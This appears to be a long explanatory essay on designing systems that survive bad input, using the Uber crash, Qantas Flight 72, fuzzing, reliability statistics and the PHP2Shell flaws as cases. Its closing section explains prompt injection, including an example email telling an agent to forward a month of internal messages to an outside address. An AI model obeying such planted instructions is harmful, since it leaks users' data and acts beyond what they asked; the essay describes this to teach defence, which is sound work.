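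Some facts favor Uber. The woman was breaking Arizona law, signs on the median directed people to the crosswalk, and no pedestrian had been hurt on that stretch in ten years. But past injuries are a poor guide to what a car will encounter. When the city later counted pedestrians there for a day, it found 66, though a nearby concert had probably raised the number.

The software failed, but so did the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* identifies her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor.

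Engineers working backwards from the harm would have included this pedestrian in their list of expected inputs. The unsafe control action is "the car does not brake when a person is moving into its lane", which covers her wherever she crosses and however the software classifies her. An engineer who asked how that could happen would soon consider that the software might mislabel a person, and then ask what it does when the label changes.

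After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's previous positions. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through the new version and reported that it would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. That version included other changes, so the simulation doesn't show how much keeping the previous positions would have helped by itself.

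### Looking for assumptions

Uber's engineers had in effect assumed that people cross at crosswalks. Schneier uses the term *security mindset* for the habit of asking how a thing can be made to fail. Yudkowsky's *AI safety mindset* repeats Schneier's example of a liquid with a unique identifier, which people paint on their valuables to prove ownership. Schneier saw that someone could paint it on another person's valuables and then call the police to claim them.

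*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* divides this habit in two. The easier half, "ordinary paranoia", is imagining attacks and blocking them one at a time. The harder half is noticing the assumptions in your own reasoning and finding a design that doesn't need them. An ordinarily paranoid programmer with a file of passwords hides the file, then encrypts it, then hides the key, assuming that nobody will find the key. A better programmer stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled value that the computer can check against what the user types but can't turn back into the password. A thief who reads the file then doesn't have the passwords, although weak ones remain easy to guess.

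The pump engineers could list a hundred ways to imitate the remote control, but it would be more manageable to write down one assumption, "only the patient's remote control sends dose commands", and ask what the pump would do if it were false.

### Should someone have to demonstrate the threat first?

A pessimist can fill a threat model with dangers that nobody has ever seen. The LessWrong post *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*, by lc, argues that security researchers have strong incentives to do this. Nobody notices when a company escapes an attack. Alarm raises researchers' salaries, and they benefit from warning about everything because people remember the warnings that came true and forget the rest.

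An attack that sounds convincing to a competent engineer is easy to describe, lc writes, but most such attacks fail in practice because of some small technical detail. People who don't know the details start "seeing ghosts", like a chess player who defends against threats that aren't on the board. In lc's imaginary conversation from the 1980s, two people who half understand a flaw in fingerd, a real program, agree on a defence against an attack that wouldn't work and leave the program open to a workable attack.

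Hackers' remedy is the rude slogan in the post's title, in which POC stands for "proof of concept". Under this rule, nobody gets credit for finding a flaw until they have demonstrated it, ideally in a real product and at least in a toy program.

One reader replied that a worked example can show that a system has security holes but not that it has none. A list of demonstrated attacks will leave out real flaws, though a list of speculations will include some false alarms. Yudkowsky's explanation is that a bridge builder has to find one design that stands up, while a security engineer needs one that withstands every possible attack, and the failure of all the attacks so far doesn't prove that the next one will fail.

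The MiniMed pumps give some support to both sides. According to MassDevice's *Report literal killer app prompted Medtronic MiniMed recall*, the researchers Billy Rios and Jonathan Butts publicised the flaws in August 2018. Medtronic and the authorities warned customers, but months of negotiation produced no fix, so the two men built a phone app to show how the flaws could kill. The recall followed in June 2019, evidently because of this demonstration. But the pumps were no safer before the app existed, and patients kept wearing them in the meantime.

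The rule in lc's post is a good one for deciding who deserves credit, but a designer has to decide whether to take a precaution. The evidence needed for that should depend on the precaution's drawbacks. A limit on dose size is so easy to add that nobody should ask for a demonstration first. If the proposal is to redesign the radio link and delay the pump by a year, patients will lose something too, and it is reasonable to want the attack shown on a test bench. Yudkowsky reports that the developers of OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, treat every bug that can crash the system as a security flaw, however exotic, without waiting for a demonstrated attack.

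### When to stop listing

Schneier advises people to put every attack they can think of into an attack tree, give it to somebody else to extend, and repeat, possibly for months. He admits they may still have forgotten one. Since no list can be proven complete, the designer needs some other reason to stop.

One sensible time to stop listing inputs is when new entries no longer change the design. A tenth way to imitate the remote control adds nothing if the pump already blocks excessive doses from any source. Engineers should first consider every channel together with every harm. With five channels and two harms, the pump has ten combinations, which a team can work through in a few days. Uber's list would have been much longer, but "camera, radar and laser sensors" combined with "the car hits a person" would have been near the top.

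The engineers will decide not to guard against some attacks, perhaps because an attacker would have to spend too much for what they could gain. The threat model should record each of these attacks with the reason and the assumption behind it, such as "nobody can bribe our programmers". If the company later adds a phone app, the engineers have to add a row to the table and check the old assumptions again. A court may also ask for the threat model to find out what the company could foresee. The engineers must turn the threats they do guard against into formal requirements, which a programmer has to implement and a tester has to check. At NATS, nobody wrote formal requirements for all of the logic on duplicate codes.

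## Building a system that stays safe when the input is bad

For each channel in the threat model, the pump's engineers need to define valid input in terms a program can check. For the remote control, a valid dose command might be a message of exactly 40 bytes, signed by the patient's own remote, with a serial number higher than the last command's and an amount between 0.1 and 25 units (these figures are invented). The pump checks all of this before the motor moves and rejects any message that fails.

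Such a rule describes the good messages, so designers don't have to anticipate the bad ones. A lift that accepts only floors 1 to 20 will reject 99 even if its designer never considered that input. The serial number in the pump's rule likewise blocks a genuine command that an attacker has recorded and sent again.

### Strict and tolerant receivers

For decades the best-known advice to programmers on this subject was more lenient. In 1980 Jon Postel, who edited many of the internet's early standards, wrote that a program should be "conservative in its sending behavior, and liberal in its receiving behavior". He had just acknowledged that people might interpret his specification differently, and he wanted their programs to work together anyway.

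Thomson and Schinazi (2023) revise this advice in *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413), written on behalf of the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees internet standards. They still want programs to survive bugs and attacks, but they no longer recommend, as a general rule, that programs tolerate input the specification doesn't cover. Some people had taken such tolerance to include guessing what the sender meant. In an insulin pump, a wrong guess could kill the patient. If a remote sends "2,5" with a decimal comma, a tolerant program might read 2.5 units, or drop the comma and read 25.

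Tolerance also lets mistakes spread. Some servers used to break off an encrypted connection if the opening message ended with an empty field. These servers were so common that anyone writing a program to connect to them had to avoid ending the message that way, and the bug became an unofficial part of the standard. Thomson and Schinazi recommend "virtuous intolerance", in which the receiver reports a fatal error so that somebody notices the fault and fixes it.

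This works only if people can update their software, as the document acknowledges. If a new pump refuses slightly faulty messages from an old remote, the patient has no working remote until someone replaces it. An early draft was named "postel-was-wrong". The final version is more careful, but the board still did not approve it unanimously. Some engineers doubted that the advice applied in every situation.

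Strict checking can also miss false input that is well formed. The tired patient who types 25 instead of 2.5 has sent a valid command, and a loose glucose sensor may send a valid reading.

### Setting one bad message aside

The designer also has to decide what happens after a check fails. On 18 November 2025, a database change at Cloudflare, a company whose network delivers many other companies' websites, put duplicate entries into a file used by its bot-detection software. The file doubled in size and went out to every machine in the network, according to the company's statement, quoted in Willison (2025). The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare takes down half the internet* explains that the software accepted at most 200 entries and normally used about 60. The software enforced this limit by crashing. If it had kept using the previous file instead, the worst result would probably have been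 slightly outdated bot detection.

Internet routers used to have a similar weakness. Routers in neighbouring networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which addresses they can reach, over a connection called a session. Under the original rule, a router that received an update with one malformed attribute had to reset the session, which discarded all the valid routes it had learned over that session.

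*Revised Error Handling for BGP UPDATE Messages* (Chen, Scudder and colleagues, 2015) explains how one bad update could reset sessions in many places. Routers pass on some attributes that they don't recognise without checking them. A malformed attribute could therefore be copied from router to router until it reached several that did check it. Each of those would then reset its session with the neighbour that sent it, even though that neighbour might have had nothing to do with the mistake.

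Under the 2015 rule, the router keeps the session and treats the routes in the bad update as withdrawn. Ignoring the update would be unsafe, because updates amend earlier ones and the router might go on using a route that no longer exists. NATS gave a similar reason for not setting aside a single flight plan. A flight-planning system can't drop a bad plan in the same way, because the aircraft is still coming, so it would have to hand the plan to a person.

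Under the new rule, some addresses may become unreachable, and routers inside one network may have inconsistent routes and send traffic in circles. Chen and colleagues consider these problems rare and less harmful than the resets. They also require routers to log the whole malformed message, because otherwise nobody would find the cause.

A receiver can set a message aside only if it can identify what the message is about. If a router can't read the list of routes in an update (the NLRI), it can't determine which ones to remove, and it may still have to reset the session. *NLRI Error handling* (Decraene and Scudder, 2025), a draft standard, addresses this case.

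### Choosing a safe state

Some errors are too serious for a system to carry on as before, so it needs a safe state to enter. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes two examples. On the railways around Gothenburg in Sweden, two separately written programs worked out the signals. If their results differed, the signals turned red, which is a good safe state for a railway. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the flaps and slats on the wings. If they disagreed for long enough, the system disconnected itself, and the crew had backup procedures for flying and landing without it.

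An insulin pump that receives bad input has no fallback that is always safe, because stopping and continuing with the last calculated dose can both be dangerous. A sensible compromise is to sound an alarm and switch to a slow, fixed rate that the patient's doctor has set in advance. That rate will be wrong for some patients at some times, but it gives them time to respond.

The problem is harder in an aircraft whose computers move the control surfaces, because either the pilots or the computers have to keep flying it. When faults make the Airbus A330's automatic protections unreliable, its computers switch to a simpler mode with fewer protections, which leaves more to the pilots. To prevent a single odd sensor reading from causing this switch, the designers also let the computers ignore a bad reading for a moment.

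### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008 that method failed on Qantas Flight 72, an A330 flying from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board. After a three-year investigation, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau published its report. *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the accident to false readings of the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the computers respond to a high reading by pushing the nose down.

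Three separate units reported the angle. For most measurements the computers used the median, or middle value, of the three reports, so that one bad report could do no harm. They treated the angle of attack differently because the sensors for units 2 and 3 sat close together on the right side of the fuselage. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both could be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct reading from the left. The computers therefore worked as follows:

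1. They normally used the average of units 1 and 2.
2. If either of these differed too much from the median of all three, the computers went back to the last good value and used it for 1.2 seconds.
3. If a unit stayed wrong for more than one second, they rejected its air data for the rest of the flight.
4. When the 1.2 seconds were over, they took a new average of units 1 and 2 and used it without first comparing it with unit 3.

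This handled a single false spike well. It also handled a reading that jumped to a wrong value and stayed there, because step 3 removed the unit before step 4 came round. But if a short spike began the 1.2 seconds and another happened to be present when they ended, step 4 let the false value in. The manufacturer reproduced the accident in a simulation with these values:

| Moment | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Value the computers used |
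|---|---|---|---|
| Before the spikes | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3°, the average |
| A spike begins | False high value | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
| 1.2 seconds later, during another spike | 50.6° | 2.3° | About 26°, the average |

The median of the three readings at that last moment would have been about 2.3°, since unit 3 was working normally. Instead the computers used 26° and moved the elevators, the surfaces on the tail that tilt the aircraft up or down, by 10° to push the nose down. The computers also limited how fast the value could change. This made matters worse because the limit didn't apply to the new average in step 4 but did apply afterwards, so the value returned to normal only gradually. The captain's stick had no effect for about 1.8 seconds.

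The nose dropped to 8.4° below the horizon, and the aircraft lost 690 feet before the captain returned it to cruising height. More than 60 passengers were in their seats with their belts unfastened, and the movement threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. Less than three minutes later the computers pushed the nose down again, though less sharply. The accident injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve people had serious injuries, and another 39 received hospital treatment. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed safely.

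No attacker was involved, as far as anyone knows. Unit 1 had probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another. It marked the results as valid, and the false angles were within the range its own tests allowed. The ATSB could not establish what triggered the fault, which had appeared only three times in more than 128 million hours of use. One of those times was on the same aircraft in 2006, when the unit sent false values for half an hour without affecting the flight path.

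A330s and their sister model, the A340, had flown 28 million hours with this software, and Flight 72 was the only known case in which such spikes pushed the nose down. That rate, about 3.6 × 10^-8 per flight hour, was within the limit of about 10^-7 that European guidance set for a failure of this severity. But it covers only accidental spikes, and someone who could forge the unit's messages could have caused the same failure by sending spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

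The manufacturer introduced the flaw while fixing an earlier problem. During a test flight in December 1991, units 2 and 3 were briefly wrong at the same time, and the computers rejected unit 1, which was right. The manufacturer then redesigned the method and added the 1.2-second memory. It considered spikes when it assessed the new design, but it knew of no unit that had produced many of them on one flight, and it concluded that no single unit's failure could cause trouble.

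The ATSB, which does not apportion blame, found that the safety assessment was consistent with the industry standards of the time. It also thought engineers could probably have found the flaw by working through every type of input in each mode of the algorithm, especially at the change from one mode to the next. That would be a huge task for a whole flight control system, but the ATSB considered it easier to justify for a change to one small part.

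Eight days after the accident, the manufacturer told crews to switch off a unit that showed these symptoms. In December 2008 the fault occurred on another Qantas A330, and the crew switched off the air data from the unit within 28 seconds, before the fault could do any harm. Qantas had new software in all its A330s by November 2009. The new software has no 1.2-second memory, and it rejects a unit whose angle-of-attack readings keep jumping.

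### Backups that share a mistake

The A330 had three primary flight computers and two secondary ones. Each primary computer also did its calculations twice, using programs from two different teams. But both teams had worked from the same flawed specification.

After the aircraft first pitched down, the checks between these programs found a discrepancy, because the two had read the spikes at slightly different moments. Primary computer 1 lost control of the elevators, and computer 2 soon took over. When another series of spikes arrived, computer 2 also pushed the nose down. The backup at NATS failed in much the same way as the main system.

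One remedy is N-version programming, in which several teams write the whole program separately and the system uses the output that most versions produce. If each of two versions fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million.

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson, whose later work led to STPA, published a test of that independence. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

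Six of the programs never failed, and the worst passed more than 99% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on about 126 of the million tests. Instead, two or more failed on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

In one pair, a program from the University of Virginia failed 323 of the 1,000,000 tests, and a program from the University of California at Irvine failed 936. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been about 0.3 (323 × 936 / 1,000,000). But the Irvine program failed all 323 tests that the Virginia program failed, so as a backup it would not have given a correct result on any of them.

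Knight and Leveson trace the shared faults to gaps in the programmers' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180° as well as when it is zero. They also suggest, as a hypothesis still to be explored, that some parts of any problem are harder than others and lead different programmers to the same mistakes.

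The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers were students with little professional experience. It doesn't show that a second version is useless. Knight and Leveson conclude that the method may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, and that a designer might need more versions to make up for it.

Cost used to be the other main objection, because ten versions cost about ten times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions again now that language models write programs cheaply. But if students at different universities made the same mistakes, programs written by one model may well share mistakes too.

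A backup is more likely to catch a mistake if it works differently. The ATSB mentions that comparing the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch, meaning how far its nose points up or down, could have helped on Flight 72. An aircraft cruising level with its nose slightly raised can hardly be meeting the air at 50°. Designers don't need to anticipate spikes or their timing to include such a check. But every extra check adds complexity and may contain errors, as the 1991 repair did.

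### Limiting what a fooled system can do

Some bad input will get past all of these defences, so the designer should also limit the harm it can do. Security engineers call one form of this *least privilege*, which means giving each part of a system only the powers its job requires. For instance, a program that displays the patient's glucose history needs to read the pump's records but not to control its motor. Limits on what AI agents may do without a person's approval follow the same principle.

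Limits of this kind made Flight 72 less dangerous than it might have been. Two automatic protections pushed the nose down together, but at the time one could move the elevators by at most 4° and the other by at most 6°. A spike could not trigger the first protection below 500 feet, because there it had to detect a high angle for two seconds before it acted, and the computers rejected any unit that was wrong for more than one second. The second worked only at high speed with the wheels and flaps up. The ATSB therefore thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have destroyed an aircraft.

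The limits could not be much tighter without weakening the protections, since a real stall may require pushing the nose down hard. Anyone who sets a limit faces this trade-off. Suppose the insulin pump may give at most 3 units an hour unless the patient presses a button to approve more. An attacker who forges high glucose readings all night could still make it deliver 24 units in eight hours, so the pump also needs a total limit for the night that is below 24 units. On a night when the patient is ill and needs more insulin, that limit will stop the pump from giving it, and an alarm will have to wake them.

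The engineers also have to protect the limit from bad input. If a radio message can change it, an attacker can raise the limit before sending the false readings. It would be safer to store the limit on a separate chip with no connection to the radio, and to allow changes to it only through the buttons on the pump.

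## Testing for inputs nobody thought of

A cap on the dose limits the harm that an unforeseen input can do, but the pump's engineers would rather find such inputs before the pump goes on sale. They can search for inputs nobody has thought of by having a computer send the pump's software millions of random or altered messages and record which ones make it fail. Programmers call this *fuzzing*.

### Random characters on a telephone line

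The method dates from a stormy night in 1988, when a researcher at the University of Wisconsin was working from home over a telephone line. Noise on the line mixed stray characters into the commands, as expected, but the researcher was surprised that these characters crashed ordinary programs.

Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, turned the accident into a test. Their program, fuzz, sent up to 100,000 random characters to another program. A script then checked for a crash and saved the input so that someone could look for the cause. They tried 88 programs, including editors, compilers and mail programs, though not every program existed on every system. On the six Unix systems they tested fully, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the programs crashed or hung. One of the bugs came from the same programming practice that had helped the Internet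 worm of 1988 spread through fingerd, the program in lc's imaginary conversation.

Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2021), in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, repeated the experiment three decades later with much the same crude tools. The table compares their results with those of the worst and best systems in the first study.

| System | Programs tested | Crashed or hung |
|---|---|---|
| HP, first study | 75 | 25 (33.3%) |
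| IBM AIX, first study | 49 | 12 (24.5%) |
| Linux, 2020 | 74 | 9 (12%) |
| MacOS, 2020 | 76 | 12 (16%) |
| FreeBSD, 2020 | 78 | 15 (19%) |

The two studies tested different lists of programs, so the rates are only roughly comparable. But some of the bugs had been in the code for years, and Miller and colleagues write that regular basic fuzzing could have caught them much earlier. Never Work in Theory's *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (2021), a review of their study, calls it depressing because free fuzzing libraries exist for every major programming language and take only a few minutes to set up. A company whose program crashes on random characters will struggle to argue that testing for such crashes was too expensive.

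### Keeping the inputs that reach new code

Purely random input rarely gets far into a program. If the pump accepts only signed messages of exactly 40 bytes, it will reject nearly all random input, and the code that calculates the dose will almost never run. Miller's group saw this in 1995 when they sent random data to programs with windows and menus. The more closely the data followed the rules for valid messages, the deeper it went and the more bugs it exposed.

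Modern fuzzers find their own way in by recording which parts of the program each input reaches:

1. The tester supplies a few valid inputs, such as recorded messages from a real remote control.
2. The fuzzer copies one of them and alters the copy, for instance by flipping a bit or repeating a few bytes.
3. It runs the program on the altered copy and notes which branches of the code ran.
4. If the program crashes or hangs, the fuzzer saves the input for a person to examine.
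5. If the copy reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the collection. Otherwise it throws the copy away.
6. It goes back to step 2.

Suppose a program fails only on inputs that begin with four particular bytes. Random guessing needs about 4.3 billion attempts (256^4). But if the program compares the bytes one at a time, each correct byte makes it run new code, and the fuzzer keeps that input to build on. The fuzzer then needs about 256 attempts per byte, or roughly 1,000 for all four, plus those wasted on changing the wrong part of the input. An attacker who times the pump's rejections finds the eight-digit code similarly, one digit at a time.

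This fails when a program checks a whole value at once. A message with a nearly correct signature gets no further than one with a completely wrong signature, so the pump's testers would have to switch off the signature check or let the fuzzer sign its own messages.

Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs fuzzers continuously on open-source software. After five months, it was processing 10 trillion test inputs a day and had found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects (Chang, Arya and colleagues, 2017, *OSS-Fuzz*). By May 2025, it had found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects (*OSS-Fuzz Delivers Continuous Fuzzing for 1,000+ OSS Projects*). The service can test a piece of code only if someone has written a fuzz target, a small program that passes the fuzzer's input to that code. Google therefore had a language model write fuzz targets, which covered over 370,000 more lines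 of code and exposed 26 bugs, according to SC Media.

A fuzzer can easily detect a software crash, but a lift's software can send the car to the wrong floor without crashing. To catch that, the tester has to give the fuzzer a rule, such as "the car never travels above the twentieth floor". The tester doesn't need to know which input might break the rule.

### What a long clean record is worth

Companies often defend a system by pointing to how long it worked. We can calculate how much that proves. Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs it ordinarily receives, and that the inputs are independent. The chance that it handles n of them in a row without failing is (1 − p)^n, so we can rule out any p that makes this chance less than 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

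NATS's software had processed about 15 million flight plans over five years before one stopped it. Just before that, the upper bound on the chance of a stoppage was 3 / 15,000,000, or 2 in 10 million per plan. At the busy-time rate of 800 plans an hour, a stoppage could still happen about every 6,250 hours, or less than nine months. At the average rate over the five years, one could happen every 20 months.

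Even this bound is too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the program stays the same. NATS's supplier rewrote much of the software in 2021, and the old version's clean record is weak evidence about the new one. If the new version had handled 6 million of the plans, the bound would be 5 in 10 million. The record was good evidence that a stoppage would be rare but no evidence that one would never happen, so it could not justify a design in which one bad plan stopped all the others.

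The bound also doesn't apply to an attacker, whose inputs don't arrive in the same way as the earlier ones. Somebody who knew how the software confused Deauville with Devil's Lake could have filed a flight plan that would make it fail every time. A clean fuzzing run doesn't rule out such an attack either, because the fuzzer's inputs resemble neither ordinary traffic nor the inputs that someone who has read the code would choose.

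### Reliability too high to test

Under the 3/n rule, the testing needed for software on which lives depend soon becomes impossible. The European guidance that applied to Flight 72 allowed a failure of that severity about once in 10 million flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing would take 30 million hours without such a failure, or more than 3,400 years on one aircraft. A330s and A340s came close to that total, flying 28 million hours with the flawed software, but only because the whole fleet was carrying passengers. For failures that could destroy an airliner, the usual limit is one in a billion hours, which would take 3 billion hours of testing to demonstrate.

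In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability such software needs. They considered two alternatives. Extrapolating from how quickly testers find and repair faults also takes far too much testing. The other alternative was to rely on separately written versions of a program, but Knight and Leveson had already shown that these may not fail independently.

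Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by a different calculation. Suppose you start with no opinion about how often a system fails and then watch it run for T hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is T / (T + t). After five years without a failure, the chance of five more is therefore only 50%. Prior knowledge can raise that chance, but it has to be very strong for a few years of testing to justify confidence in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that one can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

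A modest level of reliability is sometimes enough. If an emergency stop has to work 999 times out of 1,000, a tester can show that it does with 3,000 trials without a failure, provided the trials resemble real emergencies. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but that doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case.

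### What a proof can add

A mathematical proof can cover every input, including those that nobody has thought of. The proof for the lift program is short. The repaired program checks that each floor number is between 1 and 20 before using the table, and stops if it isn't. The table has 20 entries, one for each number that passes the check, so no input can make the program read past the end of the table.

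Proofs about real programs are much longer, and computers usually check them. Miller and colleagues took up fuzzing partly because they considered proving a whole set of Unix utilities correct "too onerous a task". Engineers have since proved some important software correct, such as seL4, the core of an operating system. The pump's engineers might write a proof only for the separate chip that stores the dose limit, since that chip is small and prevents the worst harm.

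But a proof shows only that a program has the property somebody wrote down. Proving that the A330's programs followed their flawed specification would have changed nothing, but trying to prove that a single faulty unit can't push the nose down might have exposed the flaw, because that proof would have been impossible to complete. Choosing the property takes the same skill as choosing the harms in a threat model.

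A proof also depends on assumptions about the world outside the program, and the program can still fail if one of them is false. The first proof for seL4 assumed that the hardware worked properly and that the compiler correctly translated the program into machine instructions.

No tool can examine every program and always report correctly whether a harmful input exists. Suppose somebody built such a checker. An engineer could then write a lift controller that contains the checker and runs it on the controller's own code whenever a floor number arrives. If the checker's answer is "harmless", the controller drives the car into the roof. If the answer is "harmful", the controller stops the car at a floor and opens the doors. Either answer would be wrong, so the checker can't exist. Alan Turing used a similar argument in 1936 to show that no general method can determine whether a program will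 ever stop.

This result does little to excuse any particular designer. It rules out a tool that is right about all programs, but a tool may still be right about most and return "don't know" for the rest. Designers can also write programs that are easy to check. If the floor number occupies one byte and nothing else affects the outcome, a tester can try all 256 values in an afternoon.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

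On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell. Both involved what PHP left in memory when something went wrong. PHP limits the memory that each request for a web page can use. In the first flaw, if a request reached that limit at certain moments, PHP abandoned it but could leave half-built data behind and later treat that data as valid. The second flaw could make PHP use memory that had belonged to an earlier request. On one common type of server, an attacker could use the first flaw to run any program without a password.

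The history matters for judging the developers, and the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of it. In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab audited PHP. Its report praised the code's overall quality, according to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). While fixing a flaw the audit had found, a PHP developer noticed the first signs of the memory-limit problem. The team could imagine an attack but had no concrete way to carry it out.

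They tried to repair the problem, but every repair they considered could break existing programs, create new ways to stop a server, or force changes on many extensions written by other people. The security team needed consensus but could not agree, and let the work stall and restart for months. The PHP Foundation calls the delay a "structural failure" and blames the team's decision-making and lack of resources.

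On 30 July 2026 another firm, Calif, began an audit that OpenAI funded. Twelve days later it reported a working attack based on the 2024 problem. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and Google's Wiz team reported it on 24 August. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz used both that model and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

### Why PHP's own tests missed them

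PHP already had a fuzzer, more than 20,000 test files and a tool that detects misuse of memory. *The wrong crash* (Bergmann, 2026) explains why none of them reported these flaws. The fuzzer restarted after each request, but the leftover data did no harm until a second request used it. The fuzzer also ended a test when memory ran out, which was when the first flaw appeared. The memory tool ran on special builds of PHP that clean up differently from those on real servers. Running the same tests for longer would have helped little.

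Bergmann instead wrote down a rule that every correct version of PHP should obey: when a request ends, PHP must not keep the address of anything in the memory that the request used. He built one tool that makes PHP run out of memory at any chosen point, and another that then checks whether PHP obeyed the rule. Two weeks after the October release, a test crashed in a place he hadn't expected, and the check identified the variable responsible. This was a new flaw with a severity of 9.2 out of 10, the same as the first two.

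The idea behind the first tool dates back to at least 1995, when Miller, Koski and colleagues reported in *Fuzz Revisited* that simulating a lack of memory crashed almost half of the programs they tested that way. The exact attack on PHP was new in 2026, but programmers had known for three decades that running out of memory is an input worth testing.

### Could anybody have known?

The PHP developers knew about the memory-limit problem for about two years before anyone showed how to exploit it, so their case differs from one in which the developers don't know of a problem. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the bugs of 2024 went unrepaired because nobody could exploit them. If so, the developers were in effect applying lc's rule and waiting for a proof of concept. A better defence is that every available repair had serious drawbacks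 and only a few people understood that part of the code. This defence depends on how burdensome a repair would have been, and it would be weaker for a large company that could have hired more people.

The harder cases are flaws that nobody had noticed. *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP* (Ryan A., 2026) describes another flaw, which Calif found by pairing AI models with human experts. Before 2026, a designer could reasonably have argued that two decades of use and expert review had missed it. That argument is now much weaker for software that a company still sells or maintains. Three teams reported the memory-limit attack within two weeks of each other, and Calif says it used only generally available models and no special tools. Attackers can buy access to such models too. This also matters for the "state of the art" defence, which depends on what anyone could have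 discovered at the time. It would still be unfair to judge a design from 2012 by what an audit can find in 2026, although its maker may have a duty to look again.

An AI audit does not find everything, however. Calif says that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model, and that no model can yet find "all bugs" with simple prompts. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that PHP released fixes for seven more critical flaws on 19 November, one of which existed because an earlier fix for PHP2Shell was incomplete. A company whose audit found nothing has shown some care, but it can't claim that no harmful inputs remained in its product.

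Audits also create work. From July to mid-October the PHP security team published 15 vulnerabilities and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Daubois (2026) writes in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a person reads every report and tries to reproduce it before the team, a small group of volunteers and contractors, decides anything. An AI audit therefore also needs people to sort the findings and write the repairs, which may be most of the work for a small project.

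Finding a flaw also puts the designer under time pressure. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that attempts to exploit PHP2Shell began on 17 October, four days before the patches came out. A designer who receives a credible finding and decides to wait should write down the reason and a date to review it, because if the flaw later hurts somebody, the injured person's lawyer will ask for that finding first.

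## AI models that take instructions from what they read

The developers of PHP could fix its flaws once they agreed on how, but anyone who builds a product on a language model starts with a publicly known weakness that nobody knows how to remove. A *language model* is a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. An *agent* is a language model that can also use tools, for instance to send email or run programs. Agents have to read text written by strangers, and they sometimes treat part of it as an instruction. Planting text to make this happen is an attack called *prompt injection*.

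### The dentist's email

Suppose Maria asks her email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. The model receives one long text containing the company's instructions, then Maria's request, then the messages. A message from her dentist ends with "Reply YES to confirm your appointment." The assistant should mention this in the summary, but it might send the reply itself and confirm an appointment that Maria meant to cancel.

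The dentist meant no harm, but a malicious sender can exploit the same confusion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with instructions for the agent to forward a month of internal messages to an outside address. The attacker doesn't have to pick a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. Real products have had this weakness. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could leak data without the user doing anything.

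The insulin pump can reject every message that isn't 40 bytes long with a valid signature. The assistant can't have such a rule, because a valid email may contain any sentence in any language. Deleting all the commands from incoming mail wouldn't work either, since Maria needs to know that the dentist wants an answer. And if she had asked the assistant to sort out her appointments, replying YES might have been right. Whether a sentence in an email is information or an instruction depends on what Maria asked for, so a check that looks only at the email can't determine which it is.

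### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

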